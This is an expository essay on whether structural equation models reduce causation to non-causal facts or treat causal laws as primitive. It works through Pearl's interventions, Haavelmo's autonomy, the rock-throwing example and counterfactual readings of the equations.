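# Structural equations and causation: reductive account or primitive causal laws

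## Structural equations, reduction and primitives

A structural equation gives the value of one variable as a function of others. It has a direction, in that the variables on the right determine the variable on the left. A set of such equations makes up a causal model. Researchers in economics, epidemiology and the social sciences use causal models to predict the effects of a policy or treatment, and to work out which causal hypotheses are consistent with their data. The technique goes back to the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and most current work starts from a book that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 2000. Since then, many philosophers have used the models to address the older question of what causation is.

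How much structural equations can explain about causation depends on what the equations mean. If "the variables on the right determine the variable on the left" means that they cause it, then explaining causation with structural equations presupposes causation. The explanation might still be good, as a grammar of English written in English can be. But if the equations are shorthand for non-causal facts, such as facts about probabilities or laws of nature, then causation might reduce to those facts. Philosophers disagree about which reading is right, and some think the models work equally well either way.

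### Causal models

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl 2008) gives the usual definition of a structural equation model. A modeller picks some variables, each with a range of possible values. A variable can stand for whether something happens (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't) or for a quantity such as a price. The modeller sorts the variables into exogenous and endogenous ones. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model and cover background conditions and anything else the modeller wants to take for granted. Each endogenous variable gets its value from its own single equation in the model.

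A model has a set U of exogenous variables, a set V of endogenous variables, a range for every variable, and a function F_X for each endogenous variable X. This function takes values for all the *other* variables and returns a value for X. Most of those inputs usually make no difference, so people leave them out of the written equation. Halpern and Pearl's example is X = Y + U, which gives X = 5 when Y = 3 and U = 2, whatever the value of a third variable Z. The variables that do make a difference to X are its *parents*.

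A *context* is an assignment of values to all the exogenous variables. Philosophers mostly work with acyclic models, in which the endogenous variables can be ordered so that the equation for each contains only exogenous variables and earlier endogenous ones. In an acyclic model, a context determines the value of every variable, because one can compute the endogenous variables in that order. A model with loops can have several solutions or none. If the variables take the values 0 and 1, the pair X = Y and Y = X has two solutions, and the pair X = 1 − Y and Y = X has none. Halpern and Pearl think that little is lost by setting loops aside, because a modeller can put dates on the variables, so that Monday's price affects Tuesday's demand, which affects Wednesday's price.

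The equals sign needs some care. Gallow, in *A Theory of Structural Determination*, uses the example of a digital scale. Let F be the force in newtons with which a person presses on the scale, and let S be the number of pounds on the display. Then

S := ⌈0.2248 × F⌉

where the brackets mean "round up". Someone who presses with 700 newtons gets a reading of 158. Ordinary algebra lets one turn this round and work out the force from the reading, give or take the rounding. As a *structural* equation, though, the reversed version is wrong. If the person puts one foot on the floor, the display changes. If somebody resets the display to zero, the person presses down exactly as hard as before. Gallow writes ":=" as a reminder of this, and Halpern and Pearl compare the sign to an assignment statement in a programming language, where the machine computes the right-hand side and stores the result under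 the name on the left. Most authors just write "=" and expect readers to remember.

The direction matters most when something from outside takes hold of a variable. In the formalism, an *intervention* on a variable replaces its equation with a constant and leaves all the other equations as they are. To model the resetting of the display, one strikes out the equation for S and writes S = 0. Nothing else changes, so F is still 700. To model the foot on the floor, one gives F a new value, perhaps 350, and since the equation for S is still in force the display drops to 79. (Lifting the person off the scale would also make it read 0, but that is not an intervention on S. It works *through* the equation for S, and so there would be no reason to strike the equation out.)

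The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces a model's distinctively causal content to this treatment of interventions. But an intervention, as described so far, is only a rule for rewriting equations. McDonald points out in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that it is a further question what the rewriting represents, if anything.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Philosophers of causation have a favourite example, and the version here comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first and the bottle shatters, so Billy's rock finds nothing left to hit. The model has five variables, each with the values 1 and 0: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws), SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle), BH (Billy's rock hits the bottle) and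 BS (the bottle shatters). The equations are:

- ST = 1
- BT = 1
- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

The first two lines only give the context. The other three are structural equations for the endogenous variables. In these equations, "not X" means 1 − X, "X and Y" means the smaller of the two values, and "X or Y" means the larger.

Solving the model takes three steps. Suzy throws, so SH = 1. Billy throws too, but "not SH" is 0, and the smaller of 1 and 0 is 0, so BH = 0. The larger of SH and BH is 1, so BS = 1 and the bottle shatters.

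Now suppose that Suzy's rock had not hit. We replace the equation SH = ST with SH = 0, keep the other equations, and solve again. ST is still 1 because it does not depend on SH, so Suzy throws but her rock misses in some way the model does not represent. "Not SH" is now 1, so BH = 1. BS is the larger of SH and BH, so it is 1 again and the bottle still shatters.

| | Original model | SH replaced by 0 | BS replaced by 0 |
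|---|---|---|---|
| ST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SH | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BH | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BS | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows the result of intervening on the bottle itself. Suzy's rock hits, but the bottle stays whole because something from outside keeps it whole. *Finding out* that the bottle is whole is different. Someone who knew the three structural equations, but not who had thrown, could infer from an intact bottle that neither rock hit. It would follow that Suzy didn't throw, and that Billy didn't either, since with no hit from Suzy his rock would have struck. These inferences aren't justified when an intervention has kept the bottle whole. A structural equation supports inferences in both directions from an observation, but the effects of an intervention follow only in the direction from cause to effect.

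The equation for BS covers all four combinations of SH and BH, including the one in which both rocks hit. The equation for BH rules out that combination in every context, because Billy's rock never hits when Suzy's does, so only an intervention could bring it about. The equations therefore cover more than the ways the throwing could go without intervention.

### What a reduction has to supply

A reductive account of causation explains what causation is in terms that do not presuppose causation. Hall and Paul (2013) say in *Metaphysically Reductive Causation* that, on such an account, all the facts about what happens and the fundamental laws of nature must together fix which events cause which. At a minimum, two possible worlds with the same history and the same laws cannot differ in what causes what.

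Hall and Paul want more than this kind of matching, since two sets of facts can match without either explaining the other. Suppose, to use their example, that one moment is earlier than another exactly when entropy (very roughly, disorder) increases from the first to the second. A philosopher who thinks the direction of time is a brute fact can agree, and can treat the match as an interesting discovery about entropy. A reduction must add that being earlier *consists in* lying on the low-entropy side. Likewise, a true "if and only if" statement with causation on one side is not yet a reduction of causation.

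The first of Hall and Paul's rules poses the greatest challenge to structural equations: "Thou shalt not smuggle the causal in with the basic." It is easy to break by accident. An account that appeals to laws breaks it if it gives the right answers only after someone has separated the causal laws from the others. An account that appeals to counterfactuals (statements of what would have happened had something been different) breaks it if it then explains the counterfactuals in terms of causes. Hall and Paul similarly suspect that the only way to choose the right variables and equations for a causal model may be to know already what causes what.

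An account can reduce causation without reducing everything else. Hall and Paul allow laws of nature to be mere regularities, connections between universals, or primitive, as long as the laws involve no notion of cause.

Philosophers have tried to reduce causation to physical processes, dispositions and human agency, among other things. The three bases that matter for structural equations are probabilities, counterfactuals and non-causal laws, and one case is a problem for all three. A storm often follows a fall in the barometer, but the fall doesn't cause the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both.

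According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), the central idea of probabilistic theories of causation is that causes change the probabilities of their effects. But a low barometer reading goes with a higher probability of a storm without causing one. Comparing only cases with the same air pressure rules out this false cause, because the reading then makes no difference to the probability of a storm. It doesn't show the direction of the remaining causal relations, though. If readings affected the pressure and the pressure affected storms, the reading would also stop mattering once the pressure was held fixed. Probabilities alone therefore don't distinguish this chain from the actual structure, in which the pressure affects both the reading and the storm.

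On counterfactual theories, causation depends instead on whether there would have been a storm had the barometer read higher. If we imagine that higher pressure produced the higher reading, then perhaps there would have been no storm, and the barometer would count as a cause. As McDonald explains in the second part of the same survey, the theory must exclude this way of imagining the change, and for a better reason than that it gives the wrong answer. If that reason mentions causes, the account may still be illuminating, but it is no longer reductive.

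A non-causal law connects quantities without indicating which one determines which. Some law presumably connects barometer readings with storms, and the law linking pressure to readings can equally be used to compute the pressure from the reading. So the direction has to come from somewhere else. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, looks for it in "recursive structures of laws with exogenous independence". "Recursive" means that the laws have an acyclic order, and "exogenous independence" means that the inputs from outside the system are probabilistically independent of one another. This proposal also uses probabilities, but to order the laws rather than to replace them.

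None of this has produced agreement. In *Metaphysics of Causation*, Kistler reviews accounts based on regularities and laws, probabilities, counterfactuals, interventions, powers and processes, and concludes that none so far is a complete reductive analysis. This leaves open whether they fail because causation can't be reduced or because nobody has yet found the right base.

### Three senses of "primitive"

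Someone who gives up on reduction will probably call causation *primitive*, and some authors apply that word to structural equations themselves. The word can mean at least three things, and an argument that something is primitive in one sense is often a poor argument that it is primitive in the others.

A notion is primitive *in a formalism* if the theory uses it without defining it, as some versions of geometry do with "point". Every formal theory has to leave some notions undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactual theories reports that Pearl treats structural equations as the "conceptual primitives of his framework". Despite the word "conceptual", this means only that his framework uses structural equations without defining them.

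A notion can also be primitive *among our concepts*. Perhaps nobody could explain causation to someone who lacked the idea without using words like "make", "prevent" or "bring about", which that person would not understand either.

Causation could also be primitive *in the world*, meaning that causal facts don't consist in anything more basic. A complete inventory of reality would then have to list causal facts separately.

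Something can be primitive in a formalism without being primitive in the world. Early geneticists calculated with genes for decades without being able to say what a gene was. Their rules of inheritance left the notion undefined, and genes later turned out to be stretches of DNA. A reduction can also be true without following from the meaning of a concept. If the direction of time reduces to entropy, nobody could have learned this by reflecting on the ordinary meaning of "earlier", and Hall and Paul do not count this against the reduction. Kistler similarly holds that a correct analysis of the meaning of "cause" would also be a true account of causation, but that a true account of causation might not be part of what the word means.

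Halpern and Pearl grant that it may look strange to explain causality with models that "clearly already encode causal relationships". They reply that this is not circular, because they do not aim to reduce causation to anything non-causal. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, likewise reads the equations in Pearl's framework as standing for mechanisms assumed to be causal. These statements describe the aims of a project, so they show that structural equations are primitive in the formalism but are not evidence that causation is primitive in the world. A reductionist like Papineau can use the same mathematics and try to explain the equations in non-causal terms.

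McDonald's survey supports this. Some philosophers take the equations to represent causal influence, which they leave unexplained, while others take the same equations to represent lawlike regularities or patterns of counterfactual dependence. McDonald calls the framework surprisingly neutral and suggests that people may not need a precise grasp of the metaphysics to draw causal conclusions from data.

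### Causal laws and particular causes

"Lightning can cause forest fires" is a type-level claim. It concerns lightning and fires in general, and could be true even in a year without fires. "Arson caused the fire of June 10, 2000" is a claim of *actual causation*, which relates two particular events. Both examples come from Halpern and Pearl, who aim to use type-level knowledge to answer questions about actual causation. Given a causal model and a context, they want a definition that picks out the actual causes.

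A definition of this sort that was correct in every case would reduce actual causation to type-level causal laws plus the facts about what happened on the particular occasion. That would be a considerable achievement, since one theory after another has failed on particular cases. But causation itself would remain unreduced, because the laws that the equations express are causal.

Some philosophers deny that general causal claims explain particular ones. Hall (though not necessarily Paul) thinks that general causal claims are loose generalizations about particular events, much as "hens lay eggs" is a loose generalization about hens. McDonald finds a similar assumption in much of the philosophical literature on causal models. If this assumption is right, defining actual causation in terms of type-level laws, without a further account of those laws, is circular. One could avoid the circularity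 by basing the equations on something that is neither a general causal claim nor a particular one, and counterfactuals are the obvious candidate.

The equations about Suzy and Billy are general in one sense, even though they concern particular people and objects. SH = ST is about one girl, one rock and one bottle, so it is hardly a general law in the way that a law about lightning is. But it covers Suzy's not throwing as well as her throwing, and it would be just as true on an afternoon when she stayed at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) reserves "causation" for the relation between happenings and uses "influence" for the relation between variables, as in "how much I water my plant influences how tall it grows". Influence can hold between variables that belong to one particular plant or to plants in general. In either case, a claim of influence,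 like a structural equation, is about every value that the variables might take, whereas a claim of actual causation is about the values that they did take.

### What makes a structural equation true?

Gallow calls an equation *descriptively adequate* if the actual values of the variables satisfy it, and argues that this is not enough to make the equation true. In the bottle example, Suzy's rock hits and Billy throws, so SH and BT both have the value 1, and the equation SH = BT is descriptively adequate. But whether Suzy's rock hits does not depend on whether Billy throws.

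A stricter test would require an equation to fit in every context, including the ones that never came about. SH = BT fails this test, since it goes wrong if Suzy throws and Billy doesn't. But consider these two equations for the shattering:

- BS = SH or BH
- BS = ST or BT

The two equations agree in all four contexts. The bottle breaks if at least one child throws, and otherwise it doesn't. They differ only if something interferes with the rocks in flight. If we set SH and BH both to 0 while both children throw, the upper equation gives an intact bottle and the lower one gives a broken one. In a model that includes the hits as variables, only the upper equation is correct. In a smaller model with just the throws and the shattering, the lower equation would be correct, because there would be nothing in between to interfere with. So even a perfect fit in every context doesn't settle which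 equation is correct.

The same is true of direction. SH = ST and ST = SH have the same solutions, but only the first is correct, because the second would make Suzy's throw depend on whether her rock hits. Gallow compares this to laws of nature, where a generalization can hold without exception and still be an accident. A correct equation must fit what happens, and its right-hand side must also determine its left-hand side. What does that determination consist in, and is it anything that isn't already causal?

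## Laws and autonomous mechanisms in Pearl's account

In Judea Pearl's account, each structural equation describes a mechanism by which some variables determine the value of another. These mechanisms are separate enough that one can change while the others stay the same. In *Causality* (p. 27), Pearl calls the function in such an equation "a recipe, a strategy, or a law" for the value that nature would assign to the variable on the left, given any combination of values on the right.

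Those nouns don't all mean the same thing. A recipe has a direction, from ingredients to result, but many laws of physics have none. Yet Pearl adds that the functions in his equations have the same interpretation as functions ordinarily have in physics and the natural sciences. If he is right, structural equations might just be small-scale laws of nature, and a reductionist could hope to explain causation through laws. Otherwise, the equations contain something extra, which is probably causal.

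His example comes from economics. Let Q be household demand for a product, P its price, I household income, and W the wage of the workers who make it:

- Q = b₁P + d₁I + U₁
- P = b₂Q + d₂W + U₂

U₁ and U₂ stand for factors that the model omits. The first equation describes how much households buy at a given price and income, and the second describes how the price responds to demand and wages. Price and demand affect each other, so the model has a loop, but it normally has just one solution. If a government fixes the price by decree, the second equation no longer holds, but the first still does. Households respond to the decreed price just as they would have responded to the same price in the market. Pearl calls each equation an *autonomous* mechanism because it can keep holding when another is removed in this way.

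### A multiplier and an adder

Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, a lecture that he gave in 1996 and later printed as the book's epilogue, uses a small circuit to separate structural equations from ordinary algebra. A multiplier doubles its input X, and an adder takes the result, Y, and adds 1:

- Y = 2X
- Z = Y + 1

Suppose someone intervenes on the connection between the two components and sets Y to 0. The multiplier no longer controls Y, so we replace its equation with Y = 0 and get Z = 1 whatever the value of X.

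We can rearrange the equations as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1 without changing their solutions. But as structural equations, they describe a different circuit, with Z as the input and X as the output. Setting Y to 0 in this circuit removes the equation Y = Z − 1, so X becomes 0 and Z can take any value.

We can also mix the two original equations together:

- 2X − 2Y + Z = 1
- 2X + 2Y − 3Z = −3

These equations still have the same solutions, but neither of them is "the equation for Y", so we don't know which one to strike out. Suppose X is 3 and we set Y to 0. We get Z = −5 if we keep the upper equation and Z = 3 if we keep the lower one, but the real adder gives Z = 1.

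*Causality* turns this into a general criterion. Any subset of a set of structural equations is a valid structural model, which describes the system under some intervention. So a model with n equations stands for 2ⁿ sets of equations. The model of Suzy, Billy and the bottle had three equations for its endogenous variables, which makes eight sets. The full set describes ordinary throwing, and the empty set describes a case in which something from outside settles both hits and the state of the bottle. Algebraic equations need not meet this criterion. If we drop one of the mixed equations above, the other is still a valid constraint on three numbers, but there may be no situation in which that constraint holds by itself.

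Pearl presents this as a mathematical distinction, and the two kinds of equation do obey different rules. But whether a subset of equations is valid depends on how the mechanism behaves, not on mathematics alone. The subset that contains only Z = Y + 1 is valid because the adder keeps adding 1 when somebody else takes control of Y, which is a fact about adders that nobody could learn from the equations.

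### The economists' idea of autonomy

Pearl took the idea of autonomy from economics. Ragnar Frisch used the term in a memorandum for a 1938 conference on business cycles, and Trygve Haavelmo developed it in 1944 with the example of a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find an accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed. That relation is enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of thermodynamics and friction are much more robust to such changes, because they describe how some parts behave regardless of what happens in the others.

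Haavelmo made this more exact by defining a relation as more autonomous when it holds in a larger class of the structures an economy might conceivably have. A system of equations can be solved so that each variable inside the system depends only on variables from outside it. The solved equations fit the observed data as well as the originals. If one of the original equations changes, the others still hold, by assumption, but several of the solved equations may fail at once, since each may depend on many of the originals. Haavelmo called such derived relations *confluent*. In Pearl's circuit, Z = 2X + 1 is confluent, and it fails if either the multiplier or the adder breaks.

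In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, Pearl (2014) traces a method for predicting the effects of policy to a 1943 paper by Haavelmo. Haavelmo imagines a government that adjusts its spending to hold national income at a chosen level. Only the equation for income changes, by gaining a term for government expenditure, while those for consumption and private investment stay the same. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold went further and "wiped out" the equation for the controlled variable, which Pearl's formalism calls an intervention.

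The economists did not all mean the same thing by autonomy. In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Wold distinguished Frisch's notion from that of Tjalling Koopmans. For Frisch, an autonomous feature is one that stays the same when other things change. For Koopmans, a relation is autonomous if one can break it out of one model and insert it in another. Pearl's interventions draw on both. When we set Y to 0, we move the adder's equation into a new model, as Koopmans's notion allows. The new model then gives the right answer only if the adder is unaffected by the change, which is Frisch's condition. (Nancy Cartwright, among others, doubts that real mechanisms are generally so separable.)

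Haavelmo made two further points that matter for reduction. First, no purely logical procedure can pick out the original equations from the confluent ones, so a researcher has to know something about the phenomena, or at least make a realistic guess. Second, autonomy is relative, because any system of autonomous relations might follow from a more basic system whose relations would survive still more changes. So an equation can be autonomous without describing a primitive feature of the world. Households' response to prices might be a stable mechanism for an economist's purposes and still follow from facts about psychology, or ultimately from facts that involve no notion of cause.

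### Two models with the same statistics

Pearl thinks that the content of structural equations cannot be found in probabilities, and he credits Haavelmo with seeing why. In simplified form, Haavelmo's equations are y = ax + e₁ and x = by + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are disturbances. The coefficient *a* is usually different from the slope one would find by plotting y against x.

For example, let x be a price and y the quantity that people buy, each measured as a difference from its average. Let a = −1 and b = 1 in the equations y = ax + e₁ and x = by + e₂, and let the disturbances e₁ and e₂ be independent with equal variance. Then x = (e₁ + e₂)/2 and y = (e₁ − e₂)/2, which are uncorrelated, so even years of market data would show no linear relation between price and quantity. But if a government fixed the price one unit higher, people would buy one unit less. The coefficient −1 describes this effect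 of controlling the price, which the market data alone don't reveal.

The meaning of structural coefficients was still disputed in 1992. Pearl describes an exchange in which the economist Arthur Goldberger read ax as the expected value of Y "if x were fixed". The statistician Nanny Wermuth replied that the coefficient could not mean that, because ax differs from the average of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x. In Pearl's opinion both were correct. Structural coefficients have no meaning as properties of a joint distribution (the probabilities of all the combinations of values), and statisticians then accepted no other kind of meaning.

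Pearl uses the symbol *do* to distinguish making something happen from finding that it has happened. P(rain | wet grass) is the probability of rain given that we *find* the grass wet, which is high. P(rain | do(wet grass)) is the probability of rain given that we *make* the grass wet, which is just the ordinary probability of rain. Pearl's lecture includes an example of what goes wrong without this distinction. If a computer is told that wet grass means it has rained and that breaking a certain bottle wets the grass, it will conclude that breaking the bottle means it has rained.

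The argument against reducing causation to probability is clearest in a pair of models from *Causality*. Here they are in slightly simplified form, with plain letters in place of Pearl's Greek ones:

| | Model M | Model M′ |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for X | x = u | x = u |
| Equation for Z | z = ax + e₂ | z = ax + e₂ |
| Equation for Y | y = bz + cu + e₃ | y = bz + cx + e₃ |

M and M′ differ only in their last equations, which contain u in M and x in M′. Suppose x is a pupil's hours of tutoring, z is the amount of homework they do, y is their exam mark, and u is their motivation, which nobody measures. All of these are differences from the average, and u, e₂ and e₃ are independent. In both models, tutoring leads to more homework, and homework leads to better marks. In M, motivated pupils get more tutoring and also do better in the exam for reasons unrelated to the tutoring. In M′, tutoring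 also improves marks directly, in addition to its effect through homework.

Let a = 2, b = 3 and c = 1. Among pupils whom we only observe, x and u are always equal, so y = 3(2x + e₂) + x + e₃ whether the last equation contains x or u, and the average mark for pupils with x hours of tutoring is 7x. Both models give this average, and they give the same value for every probability involving tutoring, homework and marks among the observed pupils.

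If the school assigns the tutoring, the assignment overrides the equation x = u. Tutoring then no longer correlates with motivation, and pupils with any given number of hours of tutoring have an average motivation of 0.

| | Average of Y when we find X = x | Average of Y when we set X = x |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | 7x | 6x |
| Model M′ | 7x | 7x |

In M, an extra hour of assigned tutoring raises a pupil's score by six marks, and in M′ it raises it by seven. A school cannot tell which model is correct from its records of tutoring, homework and marks, however many pupils they cover.

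The version of M above simplifies Pearl's first equation, x = u + e₁, by setting the further disturbance e₁ to zero. If e₁ varies as much as u does and is independent of it, then on average only half of any difference in x reflects a difference in u. The average observed Y at a given x is then 6.5x in M. To match the data, M′ needs a direct coefficient of 0.5 and a little more noise in its last equation. The intervention still gives different results in the two models, 6x in M and 6.5x in M′.

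This more realistic version also shows how a defender of probabilities might respond. Suppose somebody finds a way to measure motivation. In M, but not in M′, pupils with the same tutoring and homework will tend to get different marks if their motivation differs. So the probabilities over four variables can separate models that the probabilities over three could not. Pearl's example refutes the claim that causal relations among some variables reduce to the probabilities of those same variables, but it does not rule out a reduction to some wider set of probabilities, perhaps with the help of laws. Papineau's proposal is of this more ambitious kind. Pearl regards the gap as unbridgeable, and he has a point, in that a sceptic can always suggest another unmeasured factor. But a limit on what we can find out from the variables we have measured need not be a limit on what causation consists in.

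The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who reviewed Pearl's popular book *The Book of Why* for Boston Review, asks how correlation can be evidence for causation if causation does not reduce to correlation. The general answer is that evidence for a thing need not be part of what the thing is, as smoke is evidence of fire. In particular, methods that infer causes from correlations need a premise that is not statistical. A common one is *faithfulness*, roughly the assumption that when two variables are independent in the data, this is not because several influences happen to cancel out exactly. Pearl points out that nobody can test this assumption from the distribution of the observed variables. It fails in the example of price and quantity above, where the influences cancel out, and a researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that price has no effect on sales.

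### Do laws of physics have a direction?

Page 27 suggests laws as the basis instead. Pearl's lecture attributes an old difficulty with this idea to Bertrand Russell. Newton's law f = ma connects force, mass and acceleration, and any two of them determine the third. We say that force causes acceleration, but not that acceleration causes force or that the ratio of force to acceleration causes the mass, even though we can calculate the mass from that ratio. The equation doesn't support these distinctions. Russell's own complaint, made in 1913, went further. According to *Causation in a Physical World*, he argued that later events in Newtonian mechanics determine earlier ones just as earlier ones determine later ones, and concluded that causation is a folk notion with no place in mature science.

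In the 3:AM interview *the causal revolutionary*, Pearl describes the equations of physics as algebraic and symmetrical and causal relationships as directional, and says that causal statements therefore need a new calculus. This is hard to reconcile with the remark that functions in structural equations mean what functions mean in physics. If physical equations are symmetrical, their standard interpretation can't be what makes Y = 2X different from X = Y/2.

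Pearl (2014), in *On the First Law of Causal Inference*, mentions the equation for how a spring's length varies with its load as a familiar case of a structural equation. When a weight hangs from the spring, the weight determines the length. If the spring is instead squeezed between two plates that are bolted in place, the distance between the plates determines the length, and the length determines the force with which the spring pushes on them. The same law relates force to length in both arrangements, but the direction of determination differs, so the law can't be the source of the direction. Pearl also says that each equation describes "what nature listens to" before it gives a variable its value. This metaphor adds a direction that the law lacks, since a listener and a speaker have different roles.

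A second mismatch is that laws of nature are not supposed to have exceptions, while structural equations fail whenever somebody intervenes. Suppose an engine pushes a cart with force E, and we write a = E/m for the cart's acceleration. If a bystander holds the cart still, a is 0 and the equation is false. Newton's law still holds, because the bystander's push balances the engine's and the *total* force is zero. The structural equation combined the law with an assumption that nothing else was pushing. In *Causality*, Pearl similarly denies that structural equations are immutable equalities and compares them to a state of equilibrium that outside interventions disturb. Elsewhere he uses the word "law" casually, writing of "mechanisms (or 'laws,' to be fancy)" in *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl 2013), so it is probably best to take "mechanism" as his considered term.

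Russell concluded that science should do without causes. In a 1983 reply that *Causation in a Physical World* treats as the start of the modern discussion, Cartwright argued that dynamical laws cannot do the job of causal relations, because we need specifically causal information to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. Pearl illustrates the point by noting that if a rooster's crowing caused the sunrise, we could shorten the night by waking the rooster early. This is a good reason to keep causal direction, but it doesn't explain where that direction comes from.

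Pearl's lecture tries to explain the direction of causation in terms of interventions. He argues that comparing "A causes B" with "B causes A" means comparing two sets of equations, one without the equation for A and the other without the equation for B. The equations may be symmetrical when nobody intervenes, but we can tell the direction from which equation an intervention overrides. In the circuit, taking control of Y disables the multiplier but not the adder, so Z responds and X doesn't. Pearl therefore defines Y as a cause of Z if, once we remove the equation for Y, the solution for Z depends on the value we substitute for Y.

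Pearl then imagines Russell objecting that there is only one world, which all the equations of physics describe together, so there are no two sets to compare. Pearl concedes this. If the model includes the entire universe, he says, nothing is left outside it to intervene, and causality disappears. But scientists almost never study the entire universe. They treat one piece of it as "in" and the rest as "out", which allows interventions and therefore causal direction.

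According to Pearl, a causal model adds three things to a set of symmetrical equations: a division between what is inside the system and what is outside it, the assumption that each equation corresponds to an independent mechanism, and the treatment of interventions as surgery on those mechanisms. The first two can recover the direction of causation without the third. Suppose we know that a multiplier imposes the constraint 2X − Y = 0 and an adder imposes Y − Z + 1 = 0, that the two constraints are autonomous, and that X comes from outside. The multiplier's constraint then determines Y, and the adder's constraint determines Z from Y, which gives the right direction, from X to Y to Z. If Z came from outside instead, the same reasoning would give the reverse direction.

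This looks promising for a reductionist, who must still explain what makes X the variable that comes from outside. A modeller can write down Z as the input, but that won't reverse the circuit. Forcing a value on Z leaves Y and X unchanged, and the modeller's choice has to respect this fact about what affects what. Autonomy doesn't fix the direction either, since Haavelmo's general definition applies to equations of the form f(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0, which don't single out an effect variable. In Pearl's framework, the direction comes from the further requirement that every endogenous variable have its own equation.

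Pearl sometimes suggests that the way we carve up the universe *determines* the direction of causation, so there is no fact about it for the modeller to respect. He illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a person's eye, brain and hand and an object in front of them. If we single out the object, the motion of the hand causes a light ray to change its angle. If we single out the brain, the light ray causes the hand to move, which Pearl calls precisely the opposite direction. But the example doesn't require any causal relation to be reversed. The hand moves and changes the ray, the ray reaches the eye, and then the hand moves again. These are successive stages of a loop, and our choice of what to study determines which stage we consider. The spring example doesn't support Pearl's suggestion either, because the direction there changed when somebody bolted down two plates, and redescribing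 the hanging weight would not have changed it.

Pearl's reply to Russell explains how causal direction can coexist with symmetrical equations and how experiments could test for it, but it does not explain direction in other terms. To carry out the surgery, we must already know which equation is the equation for Y, and Pearl acknowledges that the operation makes no mathematical sense without a diagram to guide it. A reduction would have to explain the arrows in that diagram.

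### What Pearl takes as basic

Pearl treats structural equations as primitive in his formalism and defines interventions and counterfactuals in terms of them. This leaves open whether he also thinks causal laws are primitive in the world.

Some readers credit Pearl with a metaphysics of basic causal laws, and one passage seems to support them. In *Preface to the First Edition* (Pearl 2013, written for the original edition of 2000), he recalls that his 1988 book followed the empiricist tradition, in which probabilities are the foundation of knowledge and causal talk is a convenient way to organize them. He says he has since reversed this view and now regards causal relationships as "the fundamental building blocks both of physical reality and of human understanding", and probabilities as surface phenomena.

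However, the book's arguments support only a weaker claim. The models M and M′ show that causal information goes beyond the probabilities of the variables in the model, but they don't rule out something more basic than causation. Non-causal laws, or laws together with the arrangement of things, might underlie both the causal relationships and the probabilities. The preface is also hard to reconcile with the lecture at the end of the book. If causality disappears once we include the entire universe in the model, it can hardly be a fundamental building block of the universe. The two could be consistent if "fundamental" means fundamental for a scientist who studies some part of the world. But then the preface makes a claim about scientific models, and reductionists need not reject that claim.

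Pearl's later writing leans towards this more modest reading. *Structural counterfactuals* asks what mental representation and algorithm would let people judge conditionals so quickly and with so little disagreement. Most people agree at once that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, and very few agree that if Oswald *hadn't* killed Kennedy, someone else *would have*. Pearl answers that people manipulate a model of the world that represents their beliefs about which things are functions of which others. This is a thesis about representation and computation, so one can evaluate it by asking whether people reason in this way (Pearl admits that the evidence is mixed) and whether the algorithm is efficient. Neither question depends on what the functional relationships ultimately consist in.

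Yet two pages into the same article, he says that a structural equation describes a physical process in which nature examines the values of the other variables and assigns a value to this one. These claims are compatible. A nautical chart records what its makers believed about a coast, but the coast determines whether the chart is accurate. Similarly, a causal model can represent someone's beliefs and be true or false because of the mechanisms in the world. The metaphysical question then becomes a question about those mechanisms, which Pearl mostly leaves unanswered.

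To explain why the multiplier doubles its input, an engineer could describe the transistors inside it and replace the single equation Y = 2X with a larger set of structural equations about currents and voltages. Those equations also have directions. Someone who continued to more basic levels would presumably arrive at the symmetrical equations of physics, and would have to explain at which step the direction came in. Pearl's only suggestion is the division between in and out, but engineers can make that division correctly only because they already know which end of the multiplier is the input.

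## Counterfactuals as the source of the equations or as their product

Pearl doesn't explain why the equations have the direction they do, but counterfactuals might. On this proposal, SH = ST is correct because Suzy's rock would not have hit if she hadn't thrown. A theory of counterfactuals that never mentioned causes would then explain the equations, and causation along with them. Pearl instead thinks we use the equations to work out what would have happened, so they can't get their content from counterfactuals. The two sides agree about most counterfactuals but disagree about whether counterfactuals explain the equations or the equations explain them.

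### An equation as a list of counterfactuals

Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, presents structural equations as tools for representing patterns of counterfactual dependence. An equation abbreviates a family of counterfactuals, one for each combination of values on its right-hand side. In the bottle example, BH = BT and not SH abbreviates four:

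- If Billy threw and Suzy's rock hit, Billy's rock would not hit.
- If Billy threw and Suzy's rock didn't hit, Billy's rock would hit.
- If Billy didn't throw and Suzy's rock hit, Billy's rock would not hit.
- If Billy didn't throw and Suzy's rock didn't hit, Billy's rock would not hit.

On this reading, the equation BS = ST or BT is wrong, even though it fits every context, because it implies the false counterfactual that the bottle would break if both children threw and neither rock hit.

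The same reading rules out ST = SH, but only if we don't revise the past to suit a supposition about the present. That equation implies that if Suzy's rock had not hit, she would not have thrown, and people do sometimes reason this way. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, gives the example of Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls this second line of thought, which revises the past, *back-tracking*. He accepts that it is sometimes legitimate, but thinks that we normally hold the past fixed.

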